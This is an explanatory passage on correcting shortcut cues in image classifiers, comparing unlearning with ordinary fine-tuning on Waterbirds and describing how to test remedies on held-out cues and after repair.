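Most of CLIP's gain in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds did not require unlearning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it from 44.9% to 77.1%, and PURGE, an unlearning method, raised it to 79.6%. PURGE had a clearer advantage in average accuracy, which stayed at about 91% but fell to 81.3% with ordinary fine-tuning.

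Other methods leave the model unchanged and correct its answers as it produces them, for example by favouring answers that the picture supports. These methods need less computation, but the model keeps the learned association. The question-answering models used to test PURGE have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and it is unclear how much the method would help the largest current models.

### Testing a remedy on cues it was not built for

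A remedy can do well on familiar cues without making the classifier generally harder to mislead. To check for this, the developer should divide the cues, not just the photographs, into two groups. With 100 known cues, the developer might use 70 to build the remedy and the other 30 to test it. If the developer divided only the photographs, a cue such as a bird feeder would appear in both groups, and the remedy could succeed just by learning about feeders.

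The tester should also try each remedy on a kind of cue it wasn't designed for. A remedy for backgrounds can be tested on odd poses and written notes, and a remedy for poses can be tested on unusual rooms. Kirichenko and colleagues ran such a test and found that their background remedy improved accuracy only slightly on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other artistic versions of objects. VIAT's small gain on ObjectNet also suggests that a remedy for one cue may do little for others.

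For each cue, the test needs four groups of pictures: those with both the object and the cue, with only the object, with only the cue, and with neither. Comparing these groups can show whether a model has learned to reverse the old shortcut or has started to reject everything. Suppose a remedy raises accuracy from 50% to 75% for the cues used to build it, but only from 50% to 53% for the held-out cues. Most of its benefit is specific to the known cues. The tester should report both gains, along with any loss on ordinary photographs of the same classes.

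An attacker can also look for new weaknesses after the developer repairs the model. The tester should therefore repeat the search for cues and poses on the repaired model and stage new photographs from the results. The old photographs alone would not reveal, for example, that the model has stopped relying on feeders but now predicts "hummingbird" whenever an image contains red flowers.
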